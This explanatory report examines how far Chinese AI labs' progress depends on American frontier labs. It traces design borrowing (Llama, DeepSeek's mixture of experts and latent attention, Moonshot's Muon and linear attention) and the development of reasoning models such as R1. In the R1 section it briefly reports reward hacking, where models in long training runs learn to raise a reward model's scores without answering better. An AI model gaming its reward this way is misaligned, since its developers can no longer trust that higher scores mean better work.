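# Chinese AI developers' dependence on American frontier releases

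## What would make Chinese AI progress an independent comparison?

Chinese companies have reached most capabilities in artificial intelligence some months after American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. During those years, Chinese developers could read American papers, query American chatbots, hire people with American training, and learn from each new American product what models could do. How much of their progress depended on these sources is disputed. The answer matters for trade policy and for an argument that American laboratories use to justify their own work.

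Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, develops AI despite believing that it may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, presents this as a calculated bet. The bet depends on powerful AI "coming regardless". In that case, Anthropic holds, the world is better off with safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than with less careful developers.

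Whether the condition holds is a counterfactual question, meaning that it depends on what would have happened without some actual event or actor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a company run in the right way could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. He grants in the same essay that being ahead “also accelerates the field”. Because a world without Anthropic can't be observed, checking the claim requires a baseline, a comparison case to stand in for that world. The natural candidate is a developer that built the same technology without Anthropic's help.

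Chinese developers seem to fit the argument that if American companies don't build powerful AI, somebody else will. They have money and skilled staff, no American company controls them, and defenders of the argument usually have them in mind. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down “absolutely correct”. He made a bolder claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself wherever data and computing power come together. The blogger thezvi objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei ends up affirming his commitment to racing and says “flat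 out that others will go ahead regardless”. Even if Chinese companies would have gone ahead anyway, they might not have gone as fast with nobody in front of them.

Suppose an American lab says that its best model would have been developed anyway, and cites a Chinese developer that matched it seven months later. To judge this evidence, we need to know whether the Chinese developer had read the lab's research, seen the model succeed, studied the model itself, or hired the lab's former staff. If it had, its model is poor evidence of what would have happened without the American lab.

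### The Chinese developers

Most of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model trained to write long step-by-step text before it answers. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the weights of only some of its models. In 2025 it released the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, released the weights and technical report of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that Alibaba promised to release the weights of its next model, Qwen3.8.

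Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, develops the open-weight GLM series and has close ties to Tsinghua University, which Epoch AI lists as co-developer of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6. MiniMax and StepFun are Shanghai start-ups that have published weights. MiniMax also works on video and sound. ByteDance, which created TikTok, keeps its leading models closed but has opened some smaller ones. The field is still growing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three recent entrants from other industries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch.

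Open weights let outside investigators examine a model's architecture and test its behavior. However, the download does not include the training text, and the developer chooses what to disclose in its technical report.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of fragments, the model acquires grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. It can then continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with a list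 of further questions, because such lists are common on the web.

Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use, and it has two main parts. In the first, the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to produce answers like them. The Economist reported in February 2026 that American laboratories pay mathematicians and other experts to write step-by-step solutions for this purpose.

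The second part is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works well for mathematics with known answers and computer code with automatic tests, because nobody has to mark the work by hand. According to the Mint article, the current frontier is in this kind of trial and error, after years when laboratories improved their chatbots mainly by training them on more text. Trial and error takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese companies have less of it because they are cut off from many of the best chips.

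Developers can get outside help at each stage of development. Before pre-training, a developer must choose the network's design, the mixture of text, and how large a model to build with its available computing power, and it can find many of the answers in other people's papers. In post-training, somebody else's model can supply the worked examples or do the scoring. A company can also more easily decide to spend scarce chips on reinforcement learning if it has seen a rival succeed with it.

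### Four routes of dependence

The simplest way to depend on another developer is to download its model and build on it. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* reports that of 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent started from a Chinese model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models, so anything Chinese developers took from those models had to come less directly. OpenAI did release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but Epoch AI scores it at about 140 on the ECI, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out two days later.

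One way American work reaches Chinese developers is through **published designs**. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that can weigh every part of a text against every other part. Nearly all large language models, including Chinese ones, now use some version of it. A team that starts from the paper doesn't have to find the design itself or try the ones that would have failed.

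The **demonstration effect** is what a rival gains by learning that something works, without being shown how. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full chain of thought from users. Competitors could still see that long chains of thought and reinforcement learning had worked, and could move researchers and chips to those methods. Anthropic has treated this effect as real. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it publishes nothing about them. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

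**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might send a rival's chatbot ten thousand hard mathematics problems and train on its solutions instead of paying mathematicians to write them. The article in Mint points out that American companies commonly use distillation to make cheap models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains.

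The last route is **people**. Much of what a laboratory knows is never published, such as which training runs failed, which shortcuts were safe, and how to spot a failing run early. Staff take this knowledge with them when they leave. At OpenAI, for example, members of Anthropic's founding team worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. They did not have to rediscover any of this at Anthropic. An engineer who moves from an American laboratory to one in Beijing or Hangzhou can carry the same sort of knowledge.

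### American research, or one American laboratory?

People often confuse whether Chinese progress is independent of American AI research as a whole with whether it is independent of OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. The transformer paper matters a great deal to the first question but very little to the second. Google published it, DeepSeek built on it just as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and it would exist even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never been founded. So even if every Chinese model descended from American research, that would not show that Anthropic made any difference to Chinese progress.

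The answer may also differ between the two companies. OpenAI's record includes GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, each of which showed the whole field something new. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up that progress. If it has kept to that policy, Chinese developers could have learned little from its published designs, and would have learned mainly from Claude's outputs and from seeing what Claude can do. GPT-3 should not be credited to Anthropic, even though Anthropic's founders led the work, because they did it at OpenAI and GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic did not.

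American frontier models can also substitute for one another. In November and December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model close to the top of the ECI: Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. A Chinese team that wanted a teacher model, or a sign of what was possible, could have managed with any two of the three. Each company might then truthfully say that its own absence would have changed little for China, although the absence of all three would have changed a great deal. A company that argued "others would build it anyway" would be right, but those others would be its American rivals, which the Chinese competitor would also be following.

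### What independence would require

A Chinese result is independent of a laboratory if it would have come at about the same time had that laboratory released no models, products, papers or test results. A fair test also has to treat what departing staff take to new employers as a release, although it is not one in the ordinary sense, because otherwise the test would miss one of the four routes.

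By this standard, a visible link to an American company is weak evidence of dependence. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Flash accepts requests in OpenAI's Responses format, a standard for connecting software to a model, and works with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. DeepSeek presumably wanted to make switching easy for OpenAI's customers. Without OpenAI, it would have fitted its model to some other standard, and the model would have been about as capable. An American release may also have helped a Chinese company without leaving any trace in its code, for example by showing that an approach works and saving the company a year of hesitation.

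Dependence is also a matter of degree, and it is convenient to measure it in time. If a Chinese model appeared in January but would have appeared in April without American releases, its dependence amounts to three months. This differs from the lag, which is the time between an American model reaching a level and the first Chinese model reaching it. A developer seven months behind may be working independently but more slowly, while one a few weeks behind may be copying. Dependence can also vary between parts of one model. In a company statement relayed by Xinhua, Moonshot credits its own architecture and training methods with raising its computing efficiency by 250 percent. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show where the examples for Kimi K3's post-training came from.

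The degree of dependence also matters for policy. Amodei has argued, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. A six-month American slowdown would shorten that lead by six months if Chinese progress is wholly independent, but by only three if half of China's pace comes from following new American releases. Several people in Washington told Qian that they wanted stricter measures against distillation, to widen the lead and make a slowdown feasible. Those measures can widen the lead only if Chinese developers depend on American models to some extent, and an American slowdown would also hold them back to that extent.

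## How much of the design of Chinese models comes from American research?

Published designs are the easiest of the four routes to trace, because engineers cite the papers they build on and anyone can compare the code of open-weight models. Most of the published designs used in Chinese models came from Google, Meta and universities, though some originated in China.

### What the first models shared with Llama

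Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers in February 2023. Seven months later, *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) said that Alibaba had adopted Llama's approach for its first Qwen models, with a handful of changes. DeepSeek's first general-purpose model, released that November, had nearly the same architecture as Llama.

A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each one, an attention step lets every token (a word or fragment of a word) draw information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Meta invented few of the details. In *LLaMA* (2023), its researchers marked each departure from the 2017 transformer with the earlier model that had inspired it. These are the main parts that Meta and Alibaba both used:

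| Part | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Overall structure | Google, 2017 |
| Normalization before each step | Keeps training stable | Meta credits OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| RMSNorm | A cheaper form of normalization | University of Edinburgh, 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Function inside the feed-forward step | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 |

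The method in the last row was invented in China. Attention alone ignores word order, so a model needs a way to mark position. Su Jianlin, then at Zhuiyi in Shenzhen and now at Moonshot, proposed rotating the numbers that represent each token by an angle that grows with its position, so that a comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Meta used the method in Llama, crediting Su and his colleagues with it and naming GPT-Neo, a model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as its inspiration for using it. Alibaba then adopted the method along with most of the rest of Llama's design.

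Later Qwen models stayed close to Llama. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's transformers library, a standard code collection for running open-weight models. The attention code of Qwen3, from 2025, differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional setting that is off by default. The added lines normalize two sets of numbers in the attention step, an idea Alibaba credits to a Google team. Across the library, other models borrow 80 blocks of code from Llama, far more than from any other model. Türkoğlu warns that this measures code reuse, not influence on design. Since about 2024, the library's maintainers have written new models as edits of old ones, which inflates the count.

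Qwen3 is nevertheless a much stronger model than the first Llama. Because the attention code changed so little, most of the improvement presumably came from the training text, the training methods and the amount of computing power. Using Llama's design saved Alibaba work at the start, but anyone else who read Meta's paper could do the same.

### DeepSeek's small and shared experts

An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward step into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Google researchers showed in 2017 that this worked for language, and in 2020 Google's GShard applied it to very large transformers.

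*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes two changes that DeepSeek made to GShard's design. The first was to cut the experts into smaller pieces and use more of them at once. A layer that has 16 experts and uses two per token allows 120 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into four and using eight of the resulting 64 takes about the same amount of computation but allows about 4.4 billion combinations, and each expert can specialize more narrowly. The second change was to set aside a shared expert that processes every token, so that the remaining experts don't each have to learn the same common knowledge.

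The company tested these changes one at a time. Adding a shared expert improved GShard's results on most benchmarks, and splitting the experts into smaller ones improved them further. DeepSeek later used the design on a much larger scale. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers of V3 have one shared expert and 256 others, and the router picks eight of those 256 for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

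Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts. Google added a training penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustment to each expert's score that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. On a test model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2. In small models, the older kind of penalty performed just as well when DeepSeek calculated it over a whole batch of text instead of each passage. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the load less strictly, which another laboratory could have done without DeepSeek's method.

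Other Chinese developers turned to small experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 128 of them, uses eight at a time and has no shared expert. The paper also compares DeepSeek's shared expert with the design of Arctic, a model from the American data company Snowflake, in which every token passes through an ordinary feed-forward path as well as the experts chosen for it. Snowflake released Arctic in April 2024, three months after the DeepSeekMoE paper. Snowflake may have imitated DeepSeek, but it didn't need to, because Microsoft researchers had described a similar arrangement in 2022.

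### Latent attention

DeepSeek's best-known design contribution concerns memory. A language model writes one token at a time, using information from all the earlier tokens. Each attention head (one of many attention calculations that run side by side) computes two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called the key and the value. It uses the key to determine how relevant that token is to the new one, and reads information from the value. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

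DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, and each key and value contains 128 numbers. With ordinary attention, the cache would need, for every token and every layer,

2 × 128 heads × 128 = 32,768 numbers.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2 and kept in V3, stores a compressed summary instead. A matrix that the model learns in training reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 512, and two further matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 heads from these. In practice the rebuilding costs little, because the software can merge the two matrices with neighbouring ones, as *LIMINAL* (2025) explains. Rotary encoding would get in the way, since it rotates each key by a different amount and would fall between the matrices to be merged. DeepSeek therefore stores a separate key of 64 numbers for position, which all the heads share. The total is

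512 + 64 = 576 numbers,

about one fifty-seventh as many.

V3 has 61 layers and can handle about 131,000 tokens at once. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need a cache of some 524 gigabytes for a single conversation of that length. Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train and run the model, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache alone would fill more than six chips. Latent attention reduces it to about 9 gigabytes. The smaller cache also makes the model faster, because the chip must read the cache again for each new token. This especially helps reasoning models, which produce long outputs, and reinforcement learning, which involves many attempts at each task. A company with few chips can therefore serve more users and run more training.

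The factor of 57 exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage over its competitors, though. By 2024 many of them used grouped-query attention, a method Google researchers had published the year before, in which several heads share one key and one value. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 64 heads for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model but only eight sets of keys and values. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as with latent attention. DeepSeek claims that latent attention also matches the quality of ordinary attention, whereas sharing keys and values can reduce quality.

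DeepSeek's V3 report cites only the company's V2 paper for its method of compressing attention. Google researchers developed the underlying attention mechanism, and the rotary encoding that the method works around came from researchers in Shenzhen.

### Training in eight bits

Developers usually train language models with numbers stored in 16 bits. Using eight bits would in theory double the speed of the main calculations, but eight bits can represent only 256 different values. So to fit in one unusually large number, the software must scale down all the numbers around it, and many small ones become zero.

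For V3, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups instead of whole tables, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Activations, the intermediate results that pass through the network, get a separate scale for every 128 numbers, and parameters get one for every block of 128 by 128. The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up long series of eight-bit products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision. When DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of 16-bit training.

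The research behind DeepSeek's eight-bit training was largely American. DeepSeek credits, among others, a 2023 Microsoft paper on training language models in eight bits, and notes that Nvidia had already announced finer scaling for its next generation of chips. DeepSeek claims to be the first to show that eight-bit training works on an extremely large model. This can only mean the first to show it publicly, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the numerical precision they use in training.

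Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, which DeepSeek prices at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In the company's own tests, the pre-trained model scored 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.0 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses eleven times as many parameters for each token. The two models were also trained on different text, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's design. Such uncertainty is common in technical reports on open-weight models. Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new design or training method in 40 such reports, and only 19 came with a test that changed only that feature.

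### Moonshot's additions

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors measured in training into changes to the parameters. For years nearly everyone used Adam or its variant AdamW, which set the size of the change for each parameter separately. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating each table of parameters as a whole and evening out the change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan published the method on his own website in the United States. In a contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, Muon was 1.35 times as fast as the previous record.

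Many techniques that help a small model, such as 2019's GPT-2, fail in a large one. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes that made the Muon optimizer work at Moonshot AI. Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters to keep them from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for different tables of parameters. It then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot says a model trained with Muon needs about half as much text as one trained with Adam to reach the same result. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to PyTorch, the open-source project behind much AI software. Neither company had to invent the optimizer, but Moonshot paid to test whether it worked at scale and published the result.

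Kimi Delta Attention has a similar history. The KV cache grows with every token, even in DeepSeek's compressed form. Linear attention replaces it with a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers W that the model updates as it reads. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the update, which in simplified notation is

new W = W·D + β (v − W·D·k) kᵀ.

The memory first fades a little, at rates set by D. The model looks up the new token's key k in the faded memory, compares the result with the value v it should have found, and writes in a correction of strength β. In Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method by Songlin Yang of MIT and Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia, D is a single number, so everything in the table fades at the same rate. Moonshot gave each column its own rate, so the model can keep some kinds of information for a long time and drop others quickly.

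*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) openly extends Gated DeltaNet. It also credits Gated Linear Attention, another design by Yang and colleagues, in which each column already fades at its own rate. Yang co-wrote *Kimi Linear* too, so calling the earlier work American and the later work Chinese divides one researcher's work by country. The new model uses Kimi Delta Attention in three layers out of four and ordinary attention in the fourth, which cuts the cache by up to 75 percent. With a million tokens of text, it writes up to six times as fast. Moonshot also reports that it equals or beats a model with ordinary attention throughout.

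Alibaba used the same proportions in Qwen3.5 but kept the original method. *ArchSpace* (2026) records three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. For Kimi K3, Moonshot took the ordinary attention layers from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. A preview of the model by hfviewer (2026), a website that charts the structure of open models, lists three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of DeepSeek's latent attention. It also lists 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time.

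Moonshot's Attention Residuals change how information passes from layer to layer. In a standard transformer each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. These residual connections came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where Kaiming He and colleagues introduced them in 2015 for recognizing images. The total keeps growing, so the contribution of any one layer gets lost in it. Moonshot calls this dilution, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. Its solution is to let each layer choose:

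standard input = o₀ + o₁ + o₂ + …

Moonshot's input = a₀o₀ + a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + …

Here o₀ is the original token and the other o's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights a always add up to one, and each layer sets them by criteria it learns in training. Moonshot applies to the network's layers the same calculation that Google's transformer applies to words in a text. Keeping every earlier output takes memory, so *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that uses less, in which Moonshot combines layers into blocks and keeps one sum for each block.

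### What American developers took back

Llama is the most borrowed model in the Hugging Face library. DeepSeek-V3 is second, with 13 blocks borrowed from it, and a Qwen3 model is third, with 12. Türkoğlu doesn't break these counts down by country, so they can't show how much of the borrowing was by American developers.

Meta is the most discussed case of possible borrowing from DeepSeek. Its earlier Llama models used all their parameters for every token, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, four months after DeepSeek's V3, is a mixture of experts with a shared expert. The timing suggests DeepSeek's influence, but large models take many months to prepare, the basic method was Google's, and the French company Mistral had released a successful open mixture of experts in 2023. Meta also left out latent attention, the most distinctive part of DeepSeek's design. The shared expert is the likeliest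 borrowing, though it had a precedent at Microsoft.

The evidence on training methods is better. *Dion* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, uses Moonshot's version of Muon as its baseline, estimates how much computation that version would need for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and proposes a way to avoid its repeated calculations. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in tests on two Nvidia models, the larger with 72 billion parameters. Muon is an American invention, but these American researchers were following it up after a Chinese company had shown that it worked at scale, which is the demonstration effect in reverse. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has also used GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, in its OLMo models.

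Some American companies use Chinese weights directly. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Cursor, which makes a code editor, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Chinese developers can't depend on GPT-5 or Claude this closely, because they can't download the weights. But Airbnb and Cursor are customers looking for a cheap and capable model to adapt, so their choice doesn't show that the leading American laboratories needed Chinese help.

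Outsiders cannot tell whether American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed Chinese designs. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and Moonshot has also released the low-level software for Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis, an American chip-industry research firm, has analysed in detail. Engineers at the American laboratories can use all of this without telling anyone. Citation counts will therefore make the flow of ideas look more one-sided than it is.

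### The share of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's clearest contribution to Qwen is a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which software splits text before a model reads it. Bai and colleagues built the first Qwen's vocabulary by starting with the roughly 100,000 tokens OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then adding Chinese characters and other words to reach 152,000. About two thirds of it therefore came from OpenAI. Using OpenAI's list was more a convenience than a necessity, since DeepSeek made its own list of 128,000 tokens for V3.

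Chinese models draw more on OpenAI's older research than on its newer work. Alibaba cites OpenAI's first GPT paper, from 2018, for training a transformer to predict the next token. Meta took the position of the normalization step from GPT-3. OpenAI also developed several of the standard post-training methods, including the reinforcement-learning method PPO. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek simplified PPO to make GRPO. DeepSeek also measured V3 on two tests that OpenAI published in 2021, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

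It's hard to say how long these ideas would have taken to appear without OpenAI, but some probably wouldn't have taken long. The 2018 GPT paper used a form of the transformer that Google researchers had trained earlier that year to write Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's larger contribution was to keep making such models bigger when few others did. That is part of the demonstration effect, and it barely shows up in a list of design components.

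OpenAI stopped publishing most of its designs with GPT-4 in March 2023, before the first Qwen and DeepSeek language models came out. The architecture section of the DeepSeek-V3 report cites Google for the transformer and mixture of experts, Jianlin Su for rotary encoding, and DeepSeek's own papers, but no design from OpenAI or Anthropic. The training objective of predicting more than one token at a time follows a 2024 paper from Meta. The published designs of the Kimi models also use nothing from Anthropic.

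Like Qwen3, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b uses published work by Google and Su. It combines a mixture of experts with rotary encoding and grouped-query attention. OpenAI may keep its best ideas for its closed models, but developers in Hangzhou can't have learned those ideas from published designs.

American ideas could also have reached Chinese developers in ways that citations don't show. In the summer of 2023, reports circulated that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI never confirmed. DeepSeek published its own version of the method the following January, citing Google papers that explained how to build one. The reports about GPT-4 could also have persuaded DeepSeek that the method was worth using its chips on, but it would have had no paper to cite for that influence.

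## Did Chinese laboratories work out reasoning models for themselves?

OpenAI's o1 offers the best test of the demonstration effect, because OpenAI publicized it widely but explained very little about how it made the model. Ten weeks after o1 appeared, Chinese developers began releasing their own reasoning models. They could have trained these models on o1's outputs, adopted the approach after seeing it succeed, or worked it out independently.

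### From o1 to R1

The AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, became a standard test for reasoning models. Its answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. The table gives the share of the 2024 questions that each model solved in a single attempt, according to its developer.

| Date | Model | AIME 2024 | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | Answers and summaries of the reasoning |
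| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | Answers and full reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | Full reasoning and weights |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 79.2% | Answers and summaries of the reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | Full reasoning, weights and training method |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | Training method |

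The last three scores are practically equal. The AIME has 15 questions, so R1's lead over Kimi k1.5 is about a third of a question. R1 beat o1 on only five of eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, but it matched o1 in mathematics 130 days after OpenAI released the o1 preview.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with the preview, states that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively. A chart shows accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of computation, both in training and when the model answers a question, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation. The paper also describes skills the model learned, such as correcting its mistakes, breaking down hard steps and trying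 another approach when one failed. It includes a few complete chains of thought as samples.

OpenAI didn't disclose the training questions, the way it scored answers, or the algorithm. It showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought and gave "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons, so it evidently thought rivals could use the raw text.

Outsiders disagreed about how o1 worked. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison treated it as an extension of a familiar trick, asking a model to think step by step. Ericsson (2024), in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?*, thought OpenAI had probably added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and which Google DeepMind had used to play Go. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 uses no explicit search, and that reinforcement learning taught it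 to search within its own chain of thought. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, some of OpenAI's researchers discussed backtracking and the benefits of longer thinking, but neither the interview nor the outside accounts gave competitors a working method.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models, R1 and an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates worked examples. It took a version of V3 that had only been pre-trained and prompted it to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each.

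For every question, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each. A program then scored them by checking the final answer or running the code. It also gave credit for using the markers correctly, but never scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided reward models, networks that learn to score answers, because in long training runs a model learns to get higher scores from them without answering any better.

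The algorithm that turns these scores into training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Ignoring the markers, each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A correct answer counts for more when fewer answers are correct. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

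OpenAI's older method, PPO, also compares rewards with an expected level, but it estimates that level with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so DeepSeek had no second network to train or keep in memory. Both methods limit how much one update can change the model.

If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a later variant of GRPO, keeps only groups with at least one correct answer and at least one wrong one. The model must therefore be able to solve some of the problems before training starts. If it solves a question 5 percent of the time, 56 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, but if it solves the question 0.5 percent of the time, only 8 percent will. This may be partly why DeepSeek's early attempts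 with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. Those models also tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to the current text of the paper and the version that *Nature* published in September 2025. The version that DeepSeek posted in January 2025 gave a final score of 71.0 percent. The later text describes a jump in performance at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so the lower figure may come from an earlier point in training.

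The answers also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although this training supplied no examples of self-correction. The model's pre-training data presumably included some, since V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek had people and V3 rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more natural style. It trained the V3 base model on several thousand of them, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on further examples. This improved answers to everyday requests far more than it improved mathematics. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests such answers, rose from R1-Zero's 24.7 to R1's 87.6, while the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 77.9 to 79.8.

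Once DeepSeek had a method, using it was cheap. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the combined cost of R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of what it spent training V3, though that figure excludes the preparatory experiments.

### What Moonshot did differently

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method. Moonshot also trained its model mainly on whether the final answers were correct, and let it write very long chains of thought. The company used no tree search, no second network to estimate expected reward, and no reward model for individual steps. Like DeepSeek, it compared each answer's reward with the average for its group, but it did not divide by the standard deviation.

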